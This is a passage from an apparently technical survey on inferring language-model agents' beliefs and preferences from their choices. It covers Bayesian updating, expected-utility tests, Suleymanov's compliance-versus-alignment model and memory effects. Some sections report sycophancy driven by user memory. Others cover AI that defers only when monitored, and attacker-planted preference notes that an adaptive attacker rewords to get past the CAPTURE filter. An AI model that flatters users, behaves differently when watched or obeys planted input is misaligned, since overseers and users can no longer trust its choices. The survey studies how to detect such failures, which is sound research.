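A researcher also has to check that stated probabilities are consistent with one another before comparing them with Bayes' rule. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for questions about future events by looking for sets of probabilities that would let someone bet against the model and win whatever happened. It asks for the probabilities both in separate chats and within one chat, because consistency is easier to achieve within one chat.

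### Order, recency and bad news

A gradual learner reaches the same belief from the same reports, whatever their order. But according to the review *Everything Is Prediction*, the order of examples in the prompt often affects a language model's predictions.

Language models also fail to use preferences that are still in their context. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) had users state a preference and then ask for a recommendation some turns later. Every model followed the preference less often as the number of turns in between grew. Reminding the model to consider the user's stated preferences helped more than asking it to reason step by step or criticise its own answer. The model had therefore not lost the information, even though the decline looks like exponential forgetting. If a purchasing agent seems to have stopped giving weight to punctuality, a reminder that adds no new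 facts is an easy way to check whether it is failing to use information it already has.

*BED-LLM* (2025) reports that when a model updates by reading its earlier questions and answers, it often forms beliefs that are inconsistent with them. For example, an agent might keep suspecting that a supplier has a customs problem after an earlier answer ruled it out.

A learner can also weigh good and bad news differently. Suppose the purchasing agent gives good reports about X full weight and bad ones half. Five good and five bad reports should leave its confidence in X at 50%, but it ends at 97%. The first report moves its confidence to either 80% or 33%, which average 57%, so its confidence tends to rise whatever X is like. The Martingale Score could largely miss this, because an upward drift shows up mainly in the constant.

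Something close to this asymmetry appeared in one BayesBench task. The models followed a Reddit post about a personal conflict as it unfolded and predicted whether readers would blame the poster. Models that talked with the poster favored the poster more than models that only read the same evidence, and they played down the other party's reaction. A purchasing agent whose manager likes X might similarly give less weight to X's late deliveries. A researcher could test for this by giving matched copies of the agent the same reports with the supplier names swapped.

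### When the agent chooses its own evidence

An agent that learns by trying options can update perfectly and still learn little, because it tries the wrong things. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) measured how well Llama 3.1 70B chose its own questions. In one task it had to identify a hidden circuit, and in another it asked about pairs of films to work out what to recommend. The researchers calculated how much each possible question would be expected to reduce uncertainty. The model picked the most informative one 30% of the time in the circuit task and 0.2% of the time in the film task. (The second figure is less damning if many pairs of films are almost equally informative.)

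The model also made poor use of the information it gathered, so better questions alone would not have fixed its low accuracy. Its questions appear to have revealed enough to identify the circuit in 45% of attempts, but it gave the right answer in only 0.2%.

These tasks reward information for its own sake. A purchasing agent, however, learns by placing orders that may arrive late, so the best order is often not the most informative one. If the agent rarely tries a new supplier, it may be cautious, badly informed or bad at exploring. A researcher can narrow this down by giving one copy's delivery record to a second copy that did not choose the orders. If the second copy also reaches the wrong belief, even though the record contains enough evidence, exploration is not the only problem.

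### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could learn to update. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then saw which one the user wanted. Each user had fixed preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There were 624 possible users, few enough for the researchers to calculate exactly what a Bayesian assistant would recommend.

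Most untrained models barely improved after the first round. The best of the eight, Llama 3 70B, reached 58% accuracy, compared with 81% for the Bayesian assistant and 33% for random guessing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or extending the task to 30 rounds made no meaningful difference.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of each of three smaller models. One version trained on the flights the users wanted, and the other on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

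| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

The Bayesian's guesses were better training data than the correct answers. A plausible reason is that the evidence available in the first round isn't enough to work out the correct answer, so training on that answer rewards unjustified confidence. The Bayesian's guess always follows from what the assistant has seen.

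The skill carried over to tasks outside the training data. Gemma's final accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. With human users, the untrained models did well after a single round, because many people want similar things, such as a cheap flight. But only the fine-tuned models improved as they saw more choices.

High accuracy doesn't show that a model holds Bayesian beliefs. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of the fine-tuned Gemma models. The model trained on Bayesian guesses matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the model trained on correct answers matched it 69% of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either, so both had become largely insensitive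 to order.

The researchers then decoded each model's belief about the user from its internal activations and used it in an explicit expected-utility calculation. For the model trained on Bayesian guesses, the calculation agreed with the Bayesian assistant 86% of the time, hardly more often than the model's own recommendations did. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so that model had encoded more about the user than it used. Tsvilodub and colleagues note that a wrong recommendation can come from a wrong belief or from poor use of a correct one, and that we can't tell which from behaviour alone.

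To check whether the models' beliefs affected their recommendations, the researchers replaced part of each model's activations with those typical of a different user preference. The model trained on Bayesian guesses gave the recommendation that the new belief implied, whether that meant changing its answer or keeping it, 77% of the time. The other model did so 52% of the time, close to chance.

Even the better model may not keep a running belief and revise it each round. When the researchers let information pass only from one round to the next, the model's agreement with the Bayesian fell from 84% to 56%. When they instead let it gather evidence from all the rounds at once but not pass it along, agreement fell only to 68%. If a purchasing agent works in a similar way, its belief about X depends on having the whole delivery record in its context every time it chooses.

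### Wrong beliefs or a changing taste?

The gradual-learning model assumes both a fixed taste and Bayesian updating, so a failed martingale test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. In the earlier supplier example, an agent that is 80% sure of X values it at 1.4 points more than Y. If the agent discounts evidence by the square-root rule, an outsider can predict that this lead will fall to an average of 1.27 after the next report. The model then fails for choices between suppliers, even though the agent values a good supplier as much as before.

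Errors of this kind, such as those about coins, forecasts and opponents, are evidence against Bayesian updating, but they don't show whether taste is fixed. Choices between guaranteed outcomes can help settle that, as in Duraj's hiring example. A researcher could offer the purchasing agent a choice between a part guaranteed to arrive on time at a high price and one guaranteed to arrive a week late at a low price, and repeat the offer as reports about X come in. If the reports contain no information about the cost of delay, a purely factual error about X can't explain a change in the agent's choices.

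The flight experiments bear more directly on preferences, because an assistant that tries to choose what its user would choose has to learn the user's taste, which is the fixed but unknown quantity in the gradual-learning model. The untrained models that stopped improving after one round did not learn that taste gradually, at least in this task. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian training would help larger models or newer ones trained to reason in words.

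The persona experiments are harder to classify. Bigelow and colleagues say the examples change the model's belief about which character it should play. But a character with different values may also choose differently between guaranteed outcomes, which an observer could interpret as a change of taste. The long contracts described earlier would help distinguish the two, but neither Bigelow's team nor Qiu's offered its models any.

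## Do AI systems meet the linearity assumptions?

Many of the methods described so far assume that an agent maximises expected utility, which makes its choices linear in probabilities. Under linearity, mixing every option on a menu with the same lottery leaves the agent's choice probabilities unchanged.

The linearity assumption matters most when a choice determines the next menu. Suppose some copies of the purchasing agent pay to join a buying group, whose members can order from X, Y or Z next month, while the other copies can order only from X or Y. Nobody observes what the members would have picked from {X, Y}. A researcher could find out by allocating memberships by lottery, like the school places in Frick and colleagues' example, but only if the odds of admission don't affect which copies apply. Linearity guarantees that they don't. Without it, a conclusion about one menu after a given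 history may not carry over to another menu.

### The common-ratio problem

The standard test consists of two choices:

- $3,000 for certain, or an 80% chance of $4,000.
- A 25% chance of $3,000, or a 20% chance of $4,000.

The second choice is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the $4,000 gamble's advantage is

r × [0.8 × u(4,000) − u(3,000)]

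where r is 1 in the first choice and 0.25 in the second. Changing r can't change the sign, so a linear chooser goes for the same prize both times, whatever its attitude to risk.

People often switch from the safer option to the riskier one when both probabilities are divided by four. *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines* (Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz, 2024) cites a 1979 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which 80% of people chose a certain $3,000 over an 80% chance of $4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. One explanation is that people distort probabilities. Someone who treats 80% as 69%, 25% as 29% and 20% as 26% would value the 80% chance of $4,000 at $2,760 and take the certain $3,000. The same person would value the 20% chance of $4,000 at $1,040 and the 25% chance of $3,000 at $870, and so choose the chance of $4,000.

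The same switch would mislead someone studying the purchasing agent. Suppose 80% of copies choose a guaranteed {X, Y} menu over a gamble on a better one, but only 35% of copies still choose it when every probability is cut to a quarter of its original value. If that 35% pick Y 80% of the time, and the 45% that switched pick it 40% of the time, Y's share is 57.5% among copies that chose the menu when it was guaranteed and 80% among those that chose it at the lower probabilities.

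Noise can produce similar switches. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) explains that random choice can create a common-ratio effect even in an agent that maximises expected utility. Suppose the certain $3,000 is worth 1.5 points of utility more than the gamble, and the agent chooses by the logit formula with a noise scale of 1. It takes the $3,000 82% of the time. When the odds of both options are cut to a quarter, the difference falls to 0.375 and the agent takes the safer option 59% of the time. It therefore switches from the safer option to the riskier one, as people typically do, 33% of the time, and in the opposite direction 11% of the time. This kind of noise can pull an agent's choices towards an even split but not past it, so a change in which option the agent usually picks is better evidence of non-linearity than a few switches.

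Sampling noise also conflicts with the theory's linearity assumption. Frick and colleagues put the randomness in the utility of outcomes, so lowering the odds of getting those outcomes shrinks the randomness along with the preferred option's advantage, and choice probabilities stay the same. Temperature sampling adds noise to the answer itself, and that noise doesn't shrink with the odds. Even a language model whose scores were exactly proportional to expected utility would therefore violate linearity at any temperature above zero.

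### Language models on the classic problems

The common-ratio problem is a form of the Allais paradox, a family of problems in which people's choices violate expected utility. In an early test, *A Simple Test of Expected Utility Theory with GPT*, GPT-3.5 also violated expected utility, but in the opposite direction from people. Nobandegani and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the exact problem above, at temperature 0. It calculated the expected values and chose the $4,000 gamble in both questions. This is consistent with linearity, but GPT-4 answered each question only once, and its training data probably included discussions of the problem.

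*How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) covers a wider range of odds. It reports certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that a chooser values as much as a gamble, for GPT-4o and for people in a 1992 experiment.

| Chance of winning $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |
| GPT-4o | $5 | $25 | $50 | $75 | $95 |

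People overvalued the long shot and undervalued the near-certainty, while GPT-4o's answers equalled the expected values.

In January 2026, *Sparks of Rationality* tested the requirement across several model families. Models chose between two lotteries, then chose again after the researchers mixed both with a third. A model's score was the share of cases in which its preference stayed the same. On this and three other tests of rationality, models that reasoned before answering consistently scored higher than those that didn't. Andrews describes the violations as widespread.

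These violations may differ from those of people. In one item, both options had a 33% chance of paying $10, and otherwise one paid $30 and the other $20. The $30 option is better whatever the chooser's attitude to risk, and the prompt told the model to maximise its money. A model that gets this wrong has misunderstood the question or ignored the instruction, whereas people in the common-ratio problem may simply like certainty.

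*Sparks of Rationality* also estimated how models distort probabilities. With reasoning turned on, the small model Qwen3-4B took stated probabilities almost at face value. When the prompt told it to act afraid, it gave even high probabilities little weight. Alarming messages about late parts might similarly change how a purchasing agent weighs probabilities, as well as what it believes about its suppliers.

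Training seems to strongly affect whether a model meets these assumptions. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on gambles similar to the classic ones. Among the frontier models, reasoning models' choices had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of an agent that maximises expected payoff. For conversational models the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, probably because the researchers picked gambles that bring out human departures from expected utility. Conversational models' choices weren't much like people's either (the highest correlation was 0.42). Models trained in mathematical reasoning consistently fell in the same group as the reasoning models, including a version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose ordinary version did not.

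Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with lists of 20 or 100 past outcomes, which is closer to the information a purchasing agent has. All the frontier models moved away from maximising expected payoff, and the conversational ones moved much further than most of the reasoning ones. Some of this shift may be reasonable. If a gamble with a 70% chance of winning happens to pay out 15 times in 20, a model given only the list should estimate the chance at 75%.

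The effect of size is less clear. Ge and colleagues found that larger models tended to be closer both to people and to the payoff maximiser. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested older models and found that the larger ones were more human-like and less consistent with expected utility. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions about preferences, and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku did so for three, though the questions also covered framing and time preferences.

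The newest models mostly follow expected value. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, had models choose between a sure amount and a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. The certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, about the score of a risk-neutral agent that gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10. Claude Opus 5 was more averse to risk. Its certainty equivalent also shifted by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or separately. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, found that five of nine models took a gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value, and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower.

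Neither experiment tests linearity, because every gamble had 50–50 odds. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice, was the best fit for eight of the nine models Marks and Vollberg tested, but mainly because it captured features such as a preference for the sure amount when expected values were equal. Risk aversion is compatible with linearity, since an agent may value each extra dollar less than the last. A model that multiplies dollars by probabilities will be linear in money gambles, but may not be when the outcomes are an idle production line or an angry customer.

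An agent choosing between suppliers is also rarely told the odds. Nobandegani and colleagues asked GPT-4 about an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that were black or yellow in unknown proportions. The model preferred betting on red to betting on yellow, but preferred "yellow or black" to "red or black". No set of probabilities justifies both answers, because adding black to both bets raises their chances of winning by the same amount. Most people make the same switch. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models almost always chose an urn with known 50–50 odds over one with unknown odds. A purchasing agent with this tendency might stay with a mediocre supplier even when it has no reason to think a new one is worse.

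### Why larger models can look close to expected utility

Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility by checking whether a lottery's fitted utility equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The two values were close in larger models.

A model can be close to linear in probabilities on average and still fail a test designed to detect violations. In the common-ratio problem, the first choice is between a certain $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000, and the second is between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. An agent that values money in proportion to its amount takes the certain $3,000 if it treats 80% as anything below 75%. If it treats 20% and 25% correctly, it then chooses the chance of $4,000, which violates linearity. An error of just over five points in one probability is enough to cause this violation, but would hardly show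 up in an average over many lotteries. The models also differ in whether they reason before answering. Reasoning improves compliance, and many of the violations came from models that answered immediately.

Consistent rankings of outcomes are not evidence of linearity. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), fitted utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices for seven recent models, but the models chose between outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies, not between gambles. The rankings themselves may also be less coherent than they look. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) made step-by-step changes to the statements that models compared, and found less coherence than earlier work had suggested. Reasoning again affected coherence more than model size did.

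An agent that acts for someone else may also violate linearity because that person does. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 each participant's choices from 13 pairs of lotteries, and it correctly predicted 74% of their later choices. Its predictions were less accurate for people who made more Allais-type choices. An agent that represented those people perfectly would fail the common-ratio test when choosing for them.

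### Varying the odds of a menu

Nobody appears to have published the dynamic test for an AI system. The test offers a choice between a menu and a lottery over menus, varies the lottery's probability λ, and checks whether later choices depend on it. For the purchasing agent, it could work like this:

1. Make several thousand copies of one saved run. Half get a note that the company wants low costs and half get a note that it wants to avoid delays, so that the copies have lasting differences.
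2. Let each copy either keep next month's {X, Y} menu or apply to the buying group for {X, Y, Z}. Members pay a fee, but rejected applicants pay nothing. Tell each copy that its chance of admission, λ, is 10%, 50% or 90%.
3. Split every applicant into two further copies, and tell one that it got in and the other that it didn't. This produces as many rejections at 90% as at 10%.
4. Offer the rejected copies {X, Y} and compare Y's share across the three values of λ. Do the same for the admitted copies with {X, Y, Z}.

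If the agent is linear, the shares should match apart from sampling error. As in the replay experiment, about 400 rejected copies at each value of λ should be enough to detect a ten-point difference.

Noise alone could make the agent fail the test. Suppose membership is worth 3 points to copies that want to avoid delays and −3 points to the others, with a noise scale of 1. At λ = 90%, 94% of applicants want to avoid delays. At λ = 10%, less depends on the decision to apply, so that decision is noisier and the share falls to 57%. If copies that want to avoid delays pick Y 90% of the time and the others pick it 10% of the time, Y's share among rejected applicants is 85% at λ = 90% and 56% at λ = 10%. Repeating the test at a lower temperature would show how much of this gap comes from sampling noise.

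An agent that distorts probabilities could still pass, because a better menu is worth applying for at any odds. To detect distortion, a researcher can offer menus as the prizes in a common-ratio problem. Some copies choose between a guaranteed {X, Y} menu and an 80% chance of {X, Y, Z}. Others choose between a 25% chance of {X, Y} and a 20% chance of {X, Y, Z}. Any copy that loses has to use an expensive emergency supplier. If the agent doesn't distort probabilities, then among copies that chose {X, Y} and got it, the share that pick Y should be the same in both groups.

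If the shares differ, the odds may have affected which copies made that choice, or seeing the odds may have affected what the copies did next. To separate these explanations, the researcher can keep the same copies but change the odds in their records, along with any reasoning that mentions the odds. If the later choices change, seeing the odds had an effect.

### What can still be inferred without linearity?

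Several methods don't depend on linearity. A researcher can replay a run with different histories and compare choices from the same menu, or test whether a rejected option affects later choices. They can also offer {X, Y} directly to a copy that joined the buying group, although the unexpected menu might influence its choice. Choices between guaranteed outcomes still reveal how the agent ranks them.

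Estimates that rely on lotteries are less reliable. One way to measure the discount factor was to find the probability q at which a chance q of getting X this month is as good as getting X next month for certain. If an agent treats an 80% chance as 69% and its true discount factor is 0.69, it will be indifferent at q = 0.8, and the researcher will report a discount factor of 0.8.

The martingale test can also go wrong. In the earlier example, X was worth either 2 points more than Y or 1 point less, with equal chance, and a report was right 80% of the time. Suppose the agent updates its beliefs correctly but, when it chooses, treats 50% as 45.5%, 80% as 68.6% and 20% as 25.6%. X's lead starts at 0.36 points and averages 0.41 after the report. A researcher who assumed linearity could mistake this predictable rise for faulty updating or a change of taste.

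If the distortion is stable, the researcher can measure it by having the agent choose between sure amounts and gambles at many odds, then correct for it. But if it varies with the agent's context, as the experiment with fear suggests it can, the researcher would have to measure it again after each new experience.

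## Has the system changed its own preferences or its view of what the user wants?

When an assistant learns what its user likes, the fixed but unknown taste in the gradual-learning model is the user's. The assistant's estimate of that taste can change a lot while its own aim, to choose what the user would choose, stays the same. For example, the purchasing agent switched from X to Y after a manager complained about idle machines. It would have made the same switch if its own preferences had changed to give less weight to Y's higher price.

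More menus of suppliers can't separate the two explanations, but a new user might. Suppose the agent starts buying for a second company that it knows nothing about. If it had only learned about the first company, it should return to roughly its old estimate and buy from X. If its own taste had changed, it would keep buying from Y. (The check isn't perfect, because a sensible learner might conclude from the first company that companies in general mind the price less than it had assumed.)

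### The Luce Alignment Model

Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to separate a user's preferences from an AI's own by comparing choices across menus. In the Luce Alignment Model, the probability that the AI picks option x from menu S is

α × u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α) × v(x)/v(S)

Here u is the user's utility, v is the AI's own, and u(S) and v(S) are their totals over the menu S. Each fraction is a Luce rule, which is the logit formula written with utilities that are already exponentiated, so within each fraction an option with twice the utility is chosen twice as often. The AI's compliance, α, is the probability that it follows the user on any given choice. Its alignment is the similarity between u and v.

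An AI that shares the user's preferences and one that always defers to them make identical choices, but they carry different risks. If both become slightly less compliant, the user hardly notices a change in the first, but the second may start buying things the user dislikes.

Suppose an analyst can see both the company's choices and the agent's. The shares below come from Suleymanov's example, applied to the three suppliers.

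| | X, Y and Z on offer | Only X and Y on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 50%, 33%, 17% | 60%, 40% |
| Agent | 33%, 33%, 33% | 47%, 53% |

The agent seems indifferent when all three suppliers are available, but removing Z changes its odds of choosing X over Y from 1:1 to 7:8. Under a single Luce rule, the odds between two options don't depend on whether a third is available, so under the model, the agent must be mixing two rules.

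To find α, the analyst first measures how much the agent's odds shift. This is its share for X on the large menu times its share for Y on the small one, minus the same product with X and Y swapped:

1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45

The analyst then repeats the calculation with the agent's shares on one menu and the company's on the other, does it both ways round, and adds the results:

(1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

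Compliance is the first number divided by the second, so α is 1/2. Subtracting the company's half from the agent's shares leaves the agent's own rule, which gives 17% to X, 33% to Y and 50% to Z, the reverse of the company's ranking.

The method works because Z takes a sixth of the orders that follow the company's rule but half of those that follow the agent's own. When Z is available, most of the orders left for X and Y therefore follow the company's rule, which favours X. X's share of those orders differs by only 3.3 points between the menus, so an analyst would need about 3,500 of them from each menu to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

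If the agent's choices match the company's exactly, the analyst can't tell alignment from compliance.

### An obedient agent with the wrong idea

The model assumes that a compliant AI follows the user's actual preferences, but an AI that is still learning follows its estimate of them. Suppose an agent always defers to the company, but in March it wrongly believes that the company favours Z, Y and X in the ratio 3:2:1. Its orders follow a single Luce rule that differs from the company's, so Suleymanov's method would put its compliance at zero and treat the mistaken estimate as the agent's own preferences. By June the agent has learned the company's true preferences, and its orders match the company's. An analyst would wrongly report that the agent had become aligned or obedient, when only its estimate had changed.

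As a consistency check, the model requires every pair of options whose odds shift to give the same α. The obedient agent would pass because none of its odds shift.

The result also depends on the AI's own choices following a Luce rule. None of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested followed one exactly, and an analyst could mistake their deviations for partial compliance. Compliance must also be the same on every menu, which would not be true of an agent that defers to the company on expensive orders but not on cheap ones.

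Suleymanov's paper is theoretical and tests no AI system. The closest measurements of compliance come from Yamin and colleagues, who told their medical models how serious each kind of error was and then estimated the seriousness implied by the models' decisions. The implied values usually moved towards the stated ones, but often fell short or went too far. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and 25% at minimal effort. So a model's choices may reflect something other than what the user wants, even when the user has stated it explicitly.

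### When only the agent's choices are visible

An outsider who sees only the agent's orders doesn't know what the company would have chosen. Suleymanov proves that, with at least four options and except in rare special cases, the outsider can still infer both utilities and the proportions in which the agent mixes them, but not which utility is the company's. An agent that follows the company 75% of the time and itself 25% of the time produces the same orders as one that follows the company 25% of the time and itself 75% of the time, if the two utilities are also swapped.

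In Suleymanov's example, four options have values of 1, 2, 4 and 5 under one utility and 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2 under the other. The analyst takes the first option as the reference and compares the second with it across four menus. This produces a cubic equation with solutions 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Two of these are the true values, and each possible pair implies a level of compliance. The pair 2 and 0.8 implies 75% or 25%, 2 and 1.34 implies 41% or 59%, and 0.8 and 1.34 implies an impossible negative number. When the analyst repeats this for the other options, only 75% or 25% comes up every time.

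This shows that the agent is serving two conflicting rankings. The analyst could then use a modest number of the company's own orders to identify which ranking is the company's. If the agent's odds never shift between menus, the analyst learns much less, because the agent may be fully aligned, fully compliant or ignoring the company altogether.

Suleymanov also suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in deployment, to detect an AI that defers only when someone is monitoring it.

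### Misread menus

An agent can also make unwanted choices because it misunderstands which options are available. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) describes an AI that first interprets the menu, possibly wrongly, and then picks its favourite option from the menu as it understands it. For example, a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation might get one from a political science journal.

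Suppose the agent prefers supplier X to Y and Y to Z, but a catalogue update scrambles the supplier codes. The agent now reads X's code as Y, Y's as Z and Z's as X. When offered X and Y, it reads them as Y and Z, so it orders from Y. The order book shows a switch from X to Y, although neither the agent's preferences nor its view of what the company wants has changed. Offering one supplier at a time would expose the error, because the agent would order from Y when offered only X.

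Kops and Tsakas prove that an analyst can infer both the misreading and the ranking from an agent's choices if the agent reads one menu as part of another exactly when it is. Any misreading is then a relabelling like the one above. Their basic model assumes only that enlarging a menu never removes an option from the agent's version of it. If the agent picks Y from a small menu and X from a larger menu that contains the small one, the analyst can still infer that it prefers X to Y, because it must have considered Y both times. Other comparisons may remain unknown, so an agent can give a user only good recommendations and still rank the options differently from the user.

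The basic assumption is hard for a language model to meet, because an agent that notices Z on a list of two items must also notice it on a list of fifty. Kops and Tsakas's model is also deterministic, and they leave random choice to later work.

### Telling an agent or showing it

How well an assistant learns a user's taste depends on the evidence the user provides. Ellis and Huang gave Claude the lottery choices of 267 people, who also wrote instructions for it. Claude correctly predicted 71% of their later choices from the instructions and 74% from their past choices. With no information about the person, it predicted 65%, so learning about the individual added six to nine percentage points.

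Two well-chosen lottery questions were as useful as the written instructions. The main problem was that people described their preferences badly. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. Among those for whom one method worked better, 56% chose it, which is not significantly better than chance.

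When the models were given both a person's instructions and their past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. If a company replaced one model with the other, its agent's purchases could therefore change even though the evidence about what the company wants stayed the same. An observer could easily mistake this difference in how the agent interprets its user for a change in the agent's own preferences.

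### Growing more agreeable with a known user

Stored information about a user can also make an assistant flatter them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The table shows how often the models gave sycophantic answers with no context, and the change in percentage points when a model had a student's conversations or a memory profile made from them.

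| Model | No context | Conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

Knowledge of the user can't explain all of this. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may explain much of their effect. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after reading conversations unrelated to the student.

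In political explanations, however, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini moved closer to a student's views only when they could infer those views from the conversations. This is what one would expect if their understanding of the user had changed.

A model can also follow mistaken notes without having become more eager to please. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) calls this memory-induced sycophancy and covers cases where an assistant relies on a stored belief or preference when the task calls for facts or newer information. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models made far fewer such mistakes when their memory included users' admissions of error. Correct notes fixed 72% to 87% of the models' wrong answers to moral questions and 38% to 43% of those to science questions. The models seem to have followed their notes whether the notes were right or wrong.

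Assistants also apply true memories where they don't belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) lists errors such as repeating a preference until the user tires of it, revealing private details in the wrong setting, and personalising an answer that didn't need it. In an invented case from *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), a user asks whether DHL delivers to homes in Hoi An, and the assistant works the user's dislike of hassle into a factual answer. *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that more sophisticated memory systems tend to misapply memories more.

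*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on both problems. Irrelevant memories affected the median model's answer in 53% of cases, and the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs in 97%. The researchers used a search algorithm to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so these rates are for hard cases. The benchmark also tests whether models use memories when they should, since a model could avoid both problems by ignoring its memories.

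Misuse of this kind could make the purchasing agent appear to have a new preference. The agent may have learned something true about a manager and applied it too widely, as with the private notes that changed agents' tool settings.

### A real change of mind or a planted note

Suppose the purchasing agent finds a sentence in its input saying that the company now prefers Z. The manager may have changed their mind, or may have meant only this week's order. The sentence could also be a joke, or come from a brochure that Z wrote to influence purchasing agents.

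*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) shows a limit on how well simple filters can separate real changes in a user's preferences from false claims planted by an attacker. The limit applies to any filter that uses only where a claim came from and how long ago the agent last confirmed the old preference. Let δ measure how different real and planted claims are on those two features, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the attacker imitates real changes as closely as possible, the share of planted claims that the filter accepts plus the share of real changes that it rejects is at least 1 − δ. For example, if δ is 0.2, a filter that accepts 30% of planted claims must reject at least 50% of real changes.

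Using the full history can do better, and so can asking the user, because the answer is new information. CAPTURE does both. It keeps lasting, project-specific and temporary preferences apart, holds doubtful claims back until something confirms them, and asks a question when it is too uncertain. The researchers limited it to about one question every 12 interactions. They tested it on 480 synthetic conversations:

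| Method | Followed real changes | Followed planted claims | Planted claims from an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent claims | 85.7% | 51.6% | not tested |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

The adaptive attacker knew how CAPTURE worked and reworded its claims to get past it. This removed CAPTURE's security advantage, although CAPTURE still followed more real changes than the filter that trusted only the user. When users unknowingly pasted an attacker's text into the chat, that filter followed 43.6% of the attacker's claims, compared with 17.5% for CAPTURE. A baseline trained on the same labels came close to CAPTURE on the ordinary attacks (15.9%), which means much of the improvement came from the training data.

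### Users who change their answers

Even a genuine message from the user may not reflect a lasting preference. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They repeated six questions within and across sessions, and analysed the answers of the 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. An assistant that always predicted a person's usual answer would be wrong at about the same rate.

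Models trained on people whose choices were least stable had error rates 5 to 16 points higher than models trained on people whose choices were most stable. In three of four tests, error rates for the least stable group also rose with time since training.

Some participants gradually relied on fewer features of the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an assistant should follow their later choices. Or they may have been tired, which would make their earlier choices a better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone often can't show which happened, and recommend asking people for their reasons.

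A user whose preferences are unstable also undermines the Luce Alignment Model. Suppose the manager wants low prices on half of all days and punctuality on the other half, and the agent always does what the manager wants that day. Over the year, the agent's orders follow two rules, so an analyst who sees only those orders might mistake one rule for the agent's own preference. If the analyst could also see what the manager would have ordered, the manager's choices would shift in the same way.

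## What happens when feedback changes the model's weights?

If the purchasing agent switched to Y because of a note, it should go back to X once a manager deletes the note. If a weight update caused the switch, clearing the agent's conversations and notes won't reverse it, because the model has changed.

An update also reaches everyone who uses that copy of the model. Suppose 100 companies share a model and 99 of them complain about late parts. The remaining company's agent may then switch to Y even though its own deliveries, notes and instructions haven't changed. The developer can restore an earlier version of the weights, but that also removes anything useful the model has learned since.

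### How a reward changes a choice

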